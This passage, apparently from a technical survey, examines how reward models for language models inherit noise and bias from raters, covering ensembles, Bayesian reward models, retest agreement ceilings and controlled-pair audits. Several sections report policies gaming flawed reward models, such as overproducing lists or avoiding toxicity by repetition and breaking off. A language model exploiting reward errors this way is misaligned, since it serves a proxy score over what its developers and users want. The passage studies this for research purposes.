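Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the average score of five reward models, the policies still found outputs that all five overrated. In one task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, and lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses. After training, about half of the policy's responses contained lists. Since the raters had shown no clear preference for lists, the reward models probably shared a generalisation error. Eisenstein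 and colleagues suggest that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. An exact posterior could therefore be wide even where an ensemble agrees.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, approximate the posterior around a single trained model. This gives each response a variance Λ as well as a score r, and they rank responses by r − kΛ, where k sets the size of the penalty. They tested this by sampling up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. With the plain reward model, quality eventually fell as the number of samples grew, because the search found responses whose scores were too high. The penalty reduced this decline considerably. But a larger reward model supplied both the training labels and the final judgments of quality,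 so any bias toward length in that model would have counted as correct.

The choice of method for estimating a reward model's uncertainty may matter less than the choice of model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods and found that the model's size and initialisation affected the results most.

### What the range leaves out

Even an exact posterior covers only the rewards that the analyst considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that IRD cannot be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. If terrain in Lavaland had been represented by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would have been close. The posterior alone does not show that every candidate is far from the true reward, though a low fitted β can suggest that a feature is missing.

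Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a simple model in which the designer's errors are independent, and they leave systematic bias to future work. This is the most serious limit for the company. Suppose it collects 100 labels from the length-biased raters, all on pairs in which the wrong answer is longer, and they pick the wrong answer about 62 times. With β = 1, the probability of each wrong pick is 27% under a reward based only on correctness, and 62% under one that also gives length a weight of 1.5. The 100 labels are therefore almost 500 billion times more likely under the reward that includes length, so the posterior is narrow and centred on the biased reward.

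Inverse reward design can reveal scores that the training data do not support, but it treats a bias that all the raters share as part of what they want. If several reward models all score long answers higher, for example, they may have learned the same bias from the raters.

Assuming independence is more dangerous when combining several sources of evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to design a separate reward for each of several environments, then combined the rewards by multiplying their IRD likelihoods. Compared with designing one reward for all the environments at once, this took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if each proxy depends on nothing but the true reward and its own environment. If the company trained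 ten reward models on ten batches of labels from the same biased raters and combined them this way, it would count one shared error as ten independent pieces of evidence for rewarding length.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a learner can recover the features that matter from the rewards of several raters. Two of these assumptions are that every rater responds to all the features that matter and that no spurious feature influences every rater. A length bias found in only some of the company's raters could satisfy the second assumption, but one shared by all of them would violate it.

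### Choosing the next comparison

A wide posterior also shows which questions to ask next. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) begins with an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks the cheap nonstop flight she wants, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Plain IRD can infer only that the chosen flight was the best in the training set. Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask Alice to choose between two reward functions. One would buy a cheap overnight flight and the other a more expensive daytime flight, neither of which is her first choice. Her answer shows how much she dislikes flying at night.

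They choose the question with the greatest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the answer is hard to predict. The second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the true reward were known. If two outputs are equally good under every possible reward, the answer is hard to predict but gives no information about which reward is true.

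The company can use the same formula to choose pairs for its raters. Suppose all the weight is on either length or detail, with equal probability, and β = 1. Another pair in which length and detail rise together gains nothing. Comparing a long, empty answer with a short, empty one gains 0.04 bits. Comparing a long, empty answer with a short, detailed one gains 0.16 bits, nearly four times as much, because the two weightings predict opposite majorities.

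Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on simulated designers in a flight-buying task and a grid world, each with 20 features. As few as five questions, each built from a small random set of reward functions, led to better behaviour in new environments than plain IRD. Actively chosen questions did better still. In another test, the true reward was quadratic but the learner considered only linear rewards. It became very certain and still behaved badly in new environments, because the true reward was outside the set it considered. The method also cannot learn the value of a feature that never appears in training, such as the lava in Lavaland, without new environments.

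The simulated designers made only random errors, and the learner knew their β. With biased raters, well-chosen questions would help the learner find out more quickly how strongly the raters favour length, but not whether they are right to favour it.

A misleading starting belief can also waste questions. Merker and colleagues, whose robot told people which feature to attend to, also adjusted the robot's starting beliefs. They kept its beliefs about features that earlier demonstrations had taught well, erased those about features the person had neglected, and set the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. In simulations without instructions about what to attend to, this improved the learned reward by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with standard active learning. The company could likewise discard what its lopsided pairs seem to show about length before collecting new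 pairs. But it would have to know that length was the problem, and Merker and colleagues note that a wrong diagnosis carries over into the starting belief.

Researchers have begun to choose comparisons for language models in similar ways. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses which preference data to collect using a neural network that represents a distribution over reward functions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method with a guarantee on how many labels it needs. Both aim to reduce the number of labels needed, but a company could use the same tools to look for pairs whose ranking its current data don't determine.

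### Auditing what a language model has learned to pursue

Sometimes an auditor has only the language model's outputs from before and after training, without the comparisons or the reward model. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over rewards from such outputs. For each prompt, they treat the trained model's response as preferred to the original model's, then fit a linear reward to these pairs with a Bradley-Terry model. They add the data in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

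The main test used a language model that had been trained to avoid toxic text, with a reward based on a toxicity classifier. The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic responses, and the posterior narrowed with every round. Bou and colleagues then trained the original model on the inferred reward. With the first round's reward, the policy avoided toxic words by repeating itself and breaking off. With later rounds' rewards, it reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier. This is good practical evidence that a poorly determined reward is unsafe to optimise, even if it describes past behaviour well.

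Their measure of uncertainty, the variance of the inferred reward, had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. The form of the model accounts for part of this result, because variance in a linear model tends to grow as a response's features move away from the average.

Their approximation also treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent a case where the sum of two weights is certain but the split between them is unknown. In the length-and-detail example with 10,000 labels, this kind of approximation would put the uncertainty about the long, empty answer at about 0.02 instead of 0.71. The posterior would also keep narrowing as more of the same pairs were added, even though they give no information about the split. An auditor who wants to detect correlated features should use an approximation that tracks how the weights vary together.

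Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a single reward rather than a distribution from a language model's outputs before and after training, then split it into interpretable features. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. They attribute reward hacking to features that contribute unusually much to the reward of known bad outputs. In tests that included a bias towards long answers, this identified the responsible features with a precision above 90%. They acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same policy, and aim only for one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour.

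*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses a language model to propose objectives in words and a search to select those that best explain the changes during training. Where the researchers knew the true objectives, the selected ones accounted for more than 90% of the changes. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reduces the number of rewards that fit by concentrating on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or almost wrongly. This could backfire when raters are careless, because their choices can contradict even the true reward. In the running example, the rater with β = 0.5 does so 38% of the time.

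Neither Bou and colleagues nor Beigi and colleagues model rater bias. Their reference rewards come from classifiers and reward models, so success means recovering whatever those models reward. Such an audit could show that the company's policy optimizes for length, but not whether the raters or the reward model introduced that preference.

Methods that do model rater bias work on the labels themselves. *BA-DPO* (2026) trains a policy directly on comparisons and gives each rater a separate bias on a feature the user names, such as length. It needs a record of who gave each label, and in its experiments, correcting for length did not remove a bias on a second feature. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates how often each human rater reports one verdict when another is correct, and how strongly each AI judge favours an answer because of its position. Its model connects different raters' labels on the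 same pair only through the underlying verdict, so a length preference shared by all raters would become part of the estimated verdict.

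## Asking the same raters again

Showing a rater the same pair again is the most direct way to measure how much chance affects the rater's choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of the 75, or 68%.

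### From agreement to a ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a rater has the same probability p of picking the right answer on each occasion. The two choices match if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Therefore

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, if p is at least one half,

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

With 68% agreement, the square root is 0.6 and p is 0.8.

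This limits how well a reward model can score on a test made up of single labels. A model that always chose the right answer would match only 80% of the labels, because the other 20% are mistakes. A score of 78% would therefore be close to perfect. If the test used the majority of five independent labels for each pair, the limit would rise to 94%.

The ceiling is higher for clear preferences. Participants who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, which implies a p of about 0.85. For "slightly better", the figures are 58.6% and 0.71. The reward model in the same paper predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, about 12 points below the ceiling of roughly 85%, so label noise does not account for all of its errors.

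These figures are rough. With 75 repeats, the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, so p could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.88. A participant who answered "about the same" the second time also counted as having changed, although a rater who must pick one answer doesn't have that option.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that mistakes on the two occasions are independent. A rater who remembers the first choice may repeat it, and one who always clicks the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent unless the answers swap places. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar people find two responses, guards against both problems by repeating pairs after a long delay and in reversed order. It also includes some pairs of identical responses to check that raters are paying attention.

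The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 64% of the time on the rest. Agreement is again 68%, but average accuracy is 77%, not the 80% the formula gives. In general, agreement exceeds what the formula gives for the average p by twice the variance of p. So 80% is the most a reward model could score, and the real limit is lower if difficulty varies. It probably does, since raters typically disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

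*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer retest, in which people chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Six of the 60 choices in each session were repeated in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. In the larger of the paper's two studies, the 52 people analyzed made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. This measure slightly overstates stability, because someone who chose at random 20 times would still score about 59%.

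People changed their minds most often when, by their own standards, the two patients were nearly equal, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They do not seem to have changed their minds because they rushed. On one of the controversial cases, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

The data supported the assumption of independence less well. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's choices, then compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, compared with 88.6% for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) also reports that many people's weights on the patients' features varied considerably between sessions. Two ratings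 from the same afternoon reflect whatever weights the rater had that day, which makes the rater look too consistent, so a company should spread its repeat ratings over several days.

If a reward model scores above the ceiling, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the measurement. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) makes this a fixed rule for models that recognise emotions. A model that beats the ceiling is not counted as superhuman but is checked for a badly estimated ceiling, test labels that leaked into training, or different procedures for the model and the ceiling.

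### Steady raters who are wrong

The formula gives the same agreement for p and 1 − p, so 68% agreement could come from a rater who is right 80% of the time or one who is wrong 80% of the time. The table applies the formula to pairs in which the wrong answer is longer, using the running example's invented numbers.

| Rater | Picks the correct answer | Agrees with own earlier choice | Accuracy the formula implies |
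| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.5, no bias | 62% | 53% | 62% |
| β = 1, adds 1.5 for length | 38% | 53% | 62% |
| β = 10, adds 1.5 for length | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The retest, like agreement between two different raters, cannot distinguish the noisy rater from the length-biased one. The two raters who are almost always wrong score highest on it. A rater with a completely consistent bias agrees with themselves every time. The ceiling has the same weakness, since a reward model can reach it by copying the raters' bias.

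Repeats are more useful on pairs with verified answers. The company would find that the length-biased rater in the second row makes the same choice 62% of the time, which measures the rater's noise. It would also see the bias, because that usual choice is the wrong answer.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a preference. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. To see how much this affects feedback on AI, the researchers searched two datasets for people who had scored similar items more than once.

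One dataset was PRISM, which Raj used. In it, 1,500 people talked with language models and scored 68,371 responses, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The other was PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Two scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

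Neither figure is a rate of noise. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the others, the person may have liked one response better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are in the pool. It is 54.9% in an appendix that applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs. In PluriHarms, more than half of the 673 observations came from prompts that differed in how much harm they could do. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 large differences went in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues considered correct.

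The cleanest evidence in PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by their most likely cause.

| Type | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: nothing to have a preference about | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
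| Constructed preference: several fair ways to judge | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater seems to have misread | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The search picked out these cases because their scores differed, so they cannot go into the agreement formula. The labels are also interpretations, since the researchers had to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange. They acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently.

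Another doubt is that some of the 44 cases may have come from a single turn. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that after the opening turn in PRISM, participants scored two responses at a time, both sampled from the same model. If the model produced the same text twice, a participant would have scored it twice in the same turn. Such cases would show how imprecisely people use a rating slider, not whether their views last from one day to the next.

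### Changing only the words

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that they judged to ask for essentially the same thing in different words. Raters scored both prompts in such a pair 281 times, and in 16.7% of those cases the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. In 7.9% of the ratings of these pairs, the milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher.

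Two of the equivalent pairs show why inconsistency alone does not distinguish noise from bias. Large differences were about equally common for the reactor prompts (24.2%) and for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app (22.2%). The differences between the app questions look like noise because they nearly cancelled, with average scores of 48.2 and 49.3. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests bias, since the wording moved people in the same direction. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone who thinks the first reactor prompt is more dangerous would not call the 15-point gap an error.

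### Does inconsistency point in one direction?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in a person's scores within a theme by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's scores. The more consistent raters, those below the median ratio, rated content as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the others did. Filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

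They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. The difference is large, but there are at least two other ways to explain it.

Random answers on a scale with fixed ends pull averages towards the middle. If a harmful prompt deserves 80 out of 100 and a rater answers at random a third of the time, the rater's average falls to 70 even without a permissive bias. Harmless prompts could be used to tell the two apart, since random answers should raise their scores and a permissive bias should lower them.

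The ratio may also penalise raters who make careful distinctions, because it compares scores for different prompts instead of repeated scores for the same one. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, while another gives 90 to a dangerous request and 20 to a question about staying safe. The second rater's scores vary much more within the theme and are lower on average, but that person could be the better rater.

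The result makes it hard to treat less consistent raters as ordinary raters with extra noise. It does not show that their verdicts are the wrong ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, keeping only the more consistent raters flipped 17 verdicts, while keeping only the less consistent ones flipped 11. Filtering by consistency could harm the company in the running example, because it would remove the unbiased but noisy rater in the table above and keep the one who always picks the longer answer.

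### Objections, and what repeats cannot find

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the types of inconsistency need different treatment. They are answering the objection that better statistics could handle every type, since models that give doubtful labels less weight already exist. A score for a greeting may contain no information about values, while a score that depends on wording contains some as long as the wording stays fixed. This is a good reason to find the cause of an inconsistency before choosing a noise model, though a model with a term for wording could handle the reactor example.

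Inattention does not seem to explain all of the raters' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and type of content. The slow, unstable answers in the kidney study also count against simple carelessness. Some raters are still careless, and those who gave middling or high scores to a reply that only repeated the prompt look like examples.

Repeating items adds little to a project's cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to find someone who answers almost at random but not to rank the rest. If a rater's true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 68%, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about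 10 percentage points. Pooling all raters' repeats gives a much better estimate of the average noise.

Asking raters the same question again won't reveal that they understand it differently, because each can be consistent in their own reading. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues say consistency checks cannot detect this, and they recommend interviewing raters about how they read the criteria and testing whether particular items work differently for different groups. If raters disagree because they have different values, the company may need a separate reward for each group, but if they read one word differently, it needs clearer instructions.

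### Asking a committee instead

Most preference datasets contain no repeat labels from the same rater, so researchers have checked the labels in other ways. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human preferences, with the choices of eight leading reward models. All eight models agreed with the human label in 37.1% of pairs, four to seven agreed in 37.2%, one to three in 18.7%, and none in 7.1%. In more than a quarter of pairs, therefore, three or fewer models agreed with the human label.

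Yeh and colleagues then had three new people judge 160 of the pairs and explain their reasoning. Unlike the original raters, these three could answer that both responses were good or both bad. The researchers identified six sources of unreliable labels from the explanations. The first column of figures covers labels that the whole committee and most of the new raters rejected.

| Source | Rejected by committee and new raters | Both responses bad | New raters disagreed |
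| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the labelling mistakes are clearly rater errors. Raters who each choose carefully may still disagree when a question is subjective or when they use different criteria or thresholds, so treating that disagreement as noise would misspecify the reward model. When both responses are bad, a forced choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and the remedy is to let raters mark both as bad.

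The new raters offer some support for using the committee as a standard for judging raters. The more committee members backed an original label, the more often the new raters backed it too. But three people are a small sample, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may differ from what people really want.

The greater danger is a bias that the whole committee shares. Agreement among eight models is far weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent judges, as it was with the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues trained. If all eight models are biased towards long answers, a rater who correctly picks a short one will appear to be wrong. Testing for this bias requires pairs of answers that differ mainly in length.

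This matters because the cleaning method that Yeh and colleagues propose reverses every label that the whole committee rejects. In the harmlessness data, it also removes pairs whose labels only a few members support. A language model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. However, GPT-4o was the judge, and it could share the committee's preferences. Accuracy in predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model's test set came from its own version of the data. Removing or reversing labels that other models predict poorly raises the highest accuracy a model can reach, even if the policy gets no better.

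Yeh and colleagues also suggest a safer use of the committee, which is to send a label back to the annotators when every model disagrees with it. The committee then only selects which pairs to recheck, and people still decide the label.

### Raters whose judgment shifts together

A retest compares a rater's judgments at two different times, so it can miss anything that affects both. One such influence could be the strain of annotation work, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect gives raters shared habits. The two researchers distinguish a rater's stable traits, such as background, from the rater's state, meaning current mood, attention and self-control. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice.

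The strain could affect preference data in two ways. Raters may carry it over from other work, such as labelling violent content, in which case their choices should depend on their earlier assignments. Or the comparisons themselves may involve abuse or self-harm, in which case raters' choices should drift within a session as they see more distressing prompts. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and there is little about people who compare AI responses.

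Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- The resulting style in trained models is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer far more validation than redirection towards advice or resources.
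- On prompts that fall between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a stock refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others concern the behaviour of finished models, whose style could also come from a company's deliberate choice or a system prompt. Stable preferences over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

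The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five responses to each prompt from every model. A planned pilot would apply the audit to three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, to test whether the measures are reliable. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of those stages, so the pilot might also detect a style passing from one model to another without a human rater. The pilot could not show that strain caused the style, so that claim would remain a hypothesis even if the pilot succeeded.

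Well-timed repeats could test the hypothesis more directly. In an invented example, raters judge 100 pairs at the start of a shift and again after hours of distressing material, and 30 choices change. If the changes are noise, about 15 should go towards the more validating response and 15 away from it. A split of 25 to 5 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such tests, and would point to a change in judgment. But the company would have to test the raters both before and after they become strained. If they are already strained when the shift begins, the changes will balance and look like noise.

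## Auditing the reward model with controlled pairs

Checks on the raters' consistency cannot detect a bias that every rater shares. An auditor can look for it in the reward model instead, by changing one feature of a response and seeing which version the model scores higher. People then compare the same two versions, and the auditor checks whether they agree with the model.

Suppose the company takes a correct two-sentence answer and pads it to six sentences without adding information. The two versions form a controlled pair because they differ mainly in one feature, length. Among answers the company already has, the long ones may also be more accurate or better organised, so comparing the average scores of long and short answers would be easier but would not isolate the effect of length.

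### Rewriting twice

Auditors usually have a language model write the second version, and it seldom changes only what they asked it to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to make each one begin with a consonant and change nothing else. One review scored −7.6 before the change and −5.6 after it. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the 2-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the opening vowel.

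Their remedy is to rewrite the new version back again. The review then began with a vowel once more, still had no typos, and scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives a difference of zero, which is what one would expect for a feature as irrelevant as the first letter. In general, if Re(y, 1) is response y rewritten to have the feature and Re(y, 0) is y rewritten to lack it, the effect for a response that has the feature is

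effect = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)).

For a response that lacks the feature, the auditor adds it first and then removes it. Averaging over many responses gives the feature's average effect on the score. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from simple averages and from a single rewriting fell further below zero, while the estimate from rewriting twice stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

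The errors are sure to cancel if two assumptions hold. The unintended changes must follow the same pattern whether the language model is adding the feature or removing it, and their effect on the score must not depend on whether the feature is present. Correcting typos probably meets both conditions. Changing length is less likely to meet them, because the model has to add content to lengthen an answer and select what to remove to shorten one.

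On several leading reward models, simple averages showed a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor comparisons. An auditor who finds that long answers score higher should therefore test controlled pairs before assigning blame.

### Skew and miscalibration rate

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use double rewriting to make their pairs and summarise the results with two numbers. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human judges prefer that version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

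skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Skew is how often the model picks the version with more of the feature. The same formula with hᵢ gives the human skew. The miscalibration rate is how often the model and the human majority disagree. An ideal reward model would have a miscalibration rate of zero and a skew equal to the human skew, which need not be 50%.

Like any measure based on rankings, skew ignores the size of the score gap, so a feature can have a small average effect and a large skew.

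The miscalibration rate depends on the panel as much as on the model. Suppose the company's reward model always prefers the padded answer, and a panel of three people judges each pair. The numbers in the table are invented, like the others in the running example.

| Panel | Chance that one person picks the padded answer | Chance that the majority does | Model's miscalibration rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
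| Adds 1.5 for length, like the original raters | 82% | 91% | 9% |
| Indifferent to length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Subtracts 1 for padding | 27% | 18% | 82% |

The reward model is the same in every row. If the panel shares the original raters' bias, the model passes the audit almost perfectly.

### Five features in four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. The four reward models were built on different Gemma and Llama language models and trained on the same preference data.

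On these pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with the panel's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's, so people on average mildly disliked the features that the model rewarded. The correlations differed greatly between features.

The models seem to have learned a preference for structure from their labels and then amplified it. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. Their miscalibration rate was about 15%, the lowest of the five, because the panel liked lists too.

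Vagueness and jargon look more like faults in the models, which disagreed with the panel more than half the time on both (a miscalibration rate above 50%). If people dislike these features, a model that rewards them has presumably learned something its raters didn't mean to teach.

For structure, a label rate of 65.5% corresponds to a score gap of 0.64 at β = 1. A reward model that learned this gap would choose the list in every pair where nothing else differed, giving a skew of 100%, so a rise from 65.5% to 89.5% does not require the model to exaggerate the preference. The panel also chose lists about as often as the models did, which suggests that other differences between the responses had diluted the preference in the training pairs.

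The low miscalibration rate for structure is also less impressive than it looks. If the model picks the version with the feature at rate s, the panel does so at rate h, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree on a share s(1 − h) + h(1 − s) of pairs. With both rates at 89.5%, they would disagree on 19% of pairs. The models disagreed with the panel on 15%, which is only slightly better, so they matched its general preference for lists but showed little sign of detecting when it preferred the version without one.

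The models' skew for jargon was 47.5%, so they were close to indifferent. The panel chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. In the training sample, when only one response contained jargon, the label favoured that response 54.4% of the time. The models were much closer to their labels than to the panel. The high miscalibration rate for jargon may therefore reflect a difference between the panel and whoever made the labels, rather than misspecification.

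Vagueness is the better candidate for a model fault. Its correlation with the training labels was close to its correlation with the panel's choices, yet the models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time. Since the models departed from both the labels and the panel, the labels are unlikely to be the cause. One weakness is that three of the paper's own authors served as the panel for this feature, because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

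### Who made the labels

People made few of the training labels, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as choices by human annotators. The data collection comes from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which lists the source of every label.

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
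| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | Listed as people |

These figures are for the first version of the collection. The four audited models used the second version, which has about 5,000 fewer Magpie pairs but nearly the same shares.

Even the last row overstates the human share. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 labelled the responses in the training set and that people checked a sample of 500 items, agreeing with GPT-4 on 82% to 95%, depending on the question. Liu and colleagues then turned the labels into preferences by a rule that a refusal wins if the request is harmful and loses if it is harmless. They kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly, which removed pairs whose labels conflicted with the model's ranking.

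The 65.5% preference for structure therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's scoring, assuming the sample of 2,500 resembles the whole. ArmoRM scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected responses. If ArmoRM had a bias towards lists, the new models would have learned it from these labels, with no human rater at fault. Also, half of the Magpie pairs are about mathematics, where responses set out in steps may well be correct more often.

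The audited models' bias toward lists should not be called "amplified rater preference" when another model made most of the labels. The company should check where its own labels came from before it spends money on retraining its raters. A bias may not come from the labels at all, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some reward-model biases to the language models they are built on.

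### How far to trust the panel

For four of the five features, the panel came from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. Participants lived in the United States or Britain, had passed a test for AI-related work, and had to justify each choice in writing. These precautions are sensible but do not make the majority vote a firm standard.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three judges choosing between the two versions at random would average 75%. Actual agreement was 85.7% on vagueness, 80.7% on structure, 77.3% on jargon, 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. Judges could also answer "Tie", which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Still, the majority vote on a single length or sycophancy pair is very noisy, and part of the model's miscalibration on those features must come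 from the judges.

Pooled results are more reliable than single votes. The panel preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of length pairs, while the models preferred it in 60.1%. With 100 pairs, the panel's figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap is probably real. But a model that always chose the shorter version, as the panel usually did, would still have a miscalibration rate of 33.7%.

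The panel's dislike of length is also weak evidence of how the original raters behaved. In a controlled pair the padding is easy to see, because the same content appears next to it in fewer words. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features may be more noticeable in these pairs than in training data. A rater who rejects obvious padding could still favour the longer of two unrelated answers. To test this, the company could mix controlled pairs into its original raters' normal work and compare their choices on controlled and ordinary pairs.

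Who sits on the panel also matters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the preferences of seven reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models consistently agreed with some groups more than others, and most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The surveys covered social and political opinions, on which groups probably differ more than they do on padding. On contested topics, though, an auditor could raise or lower a model's miscalibration rate by recruiting different people.

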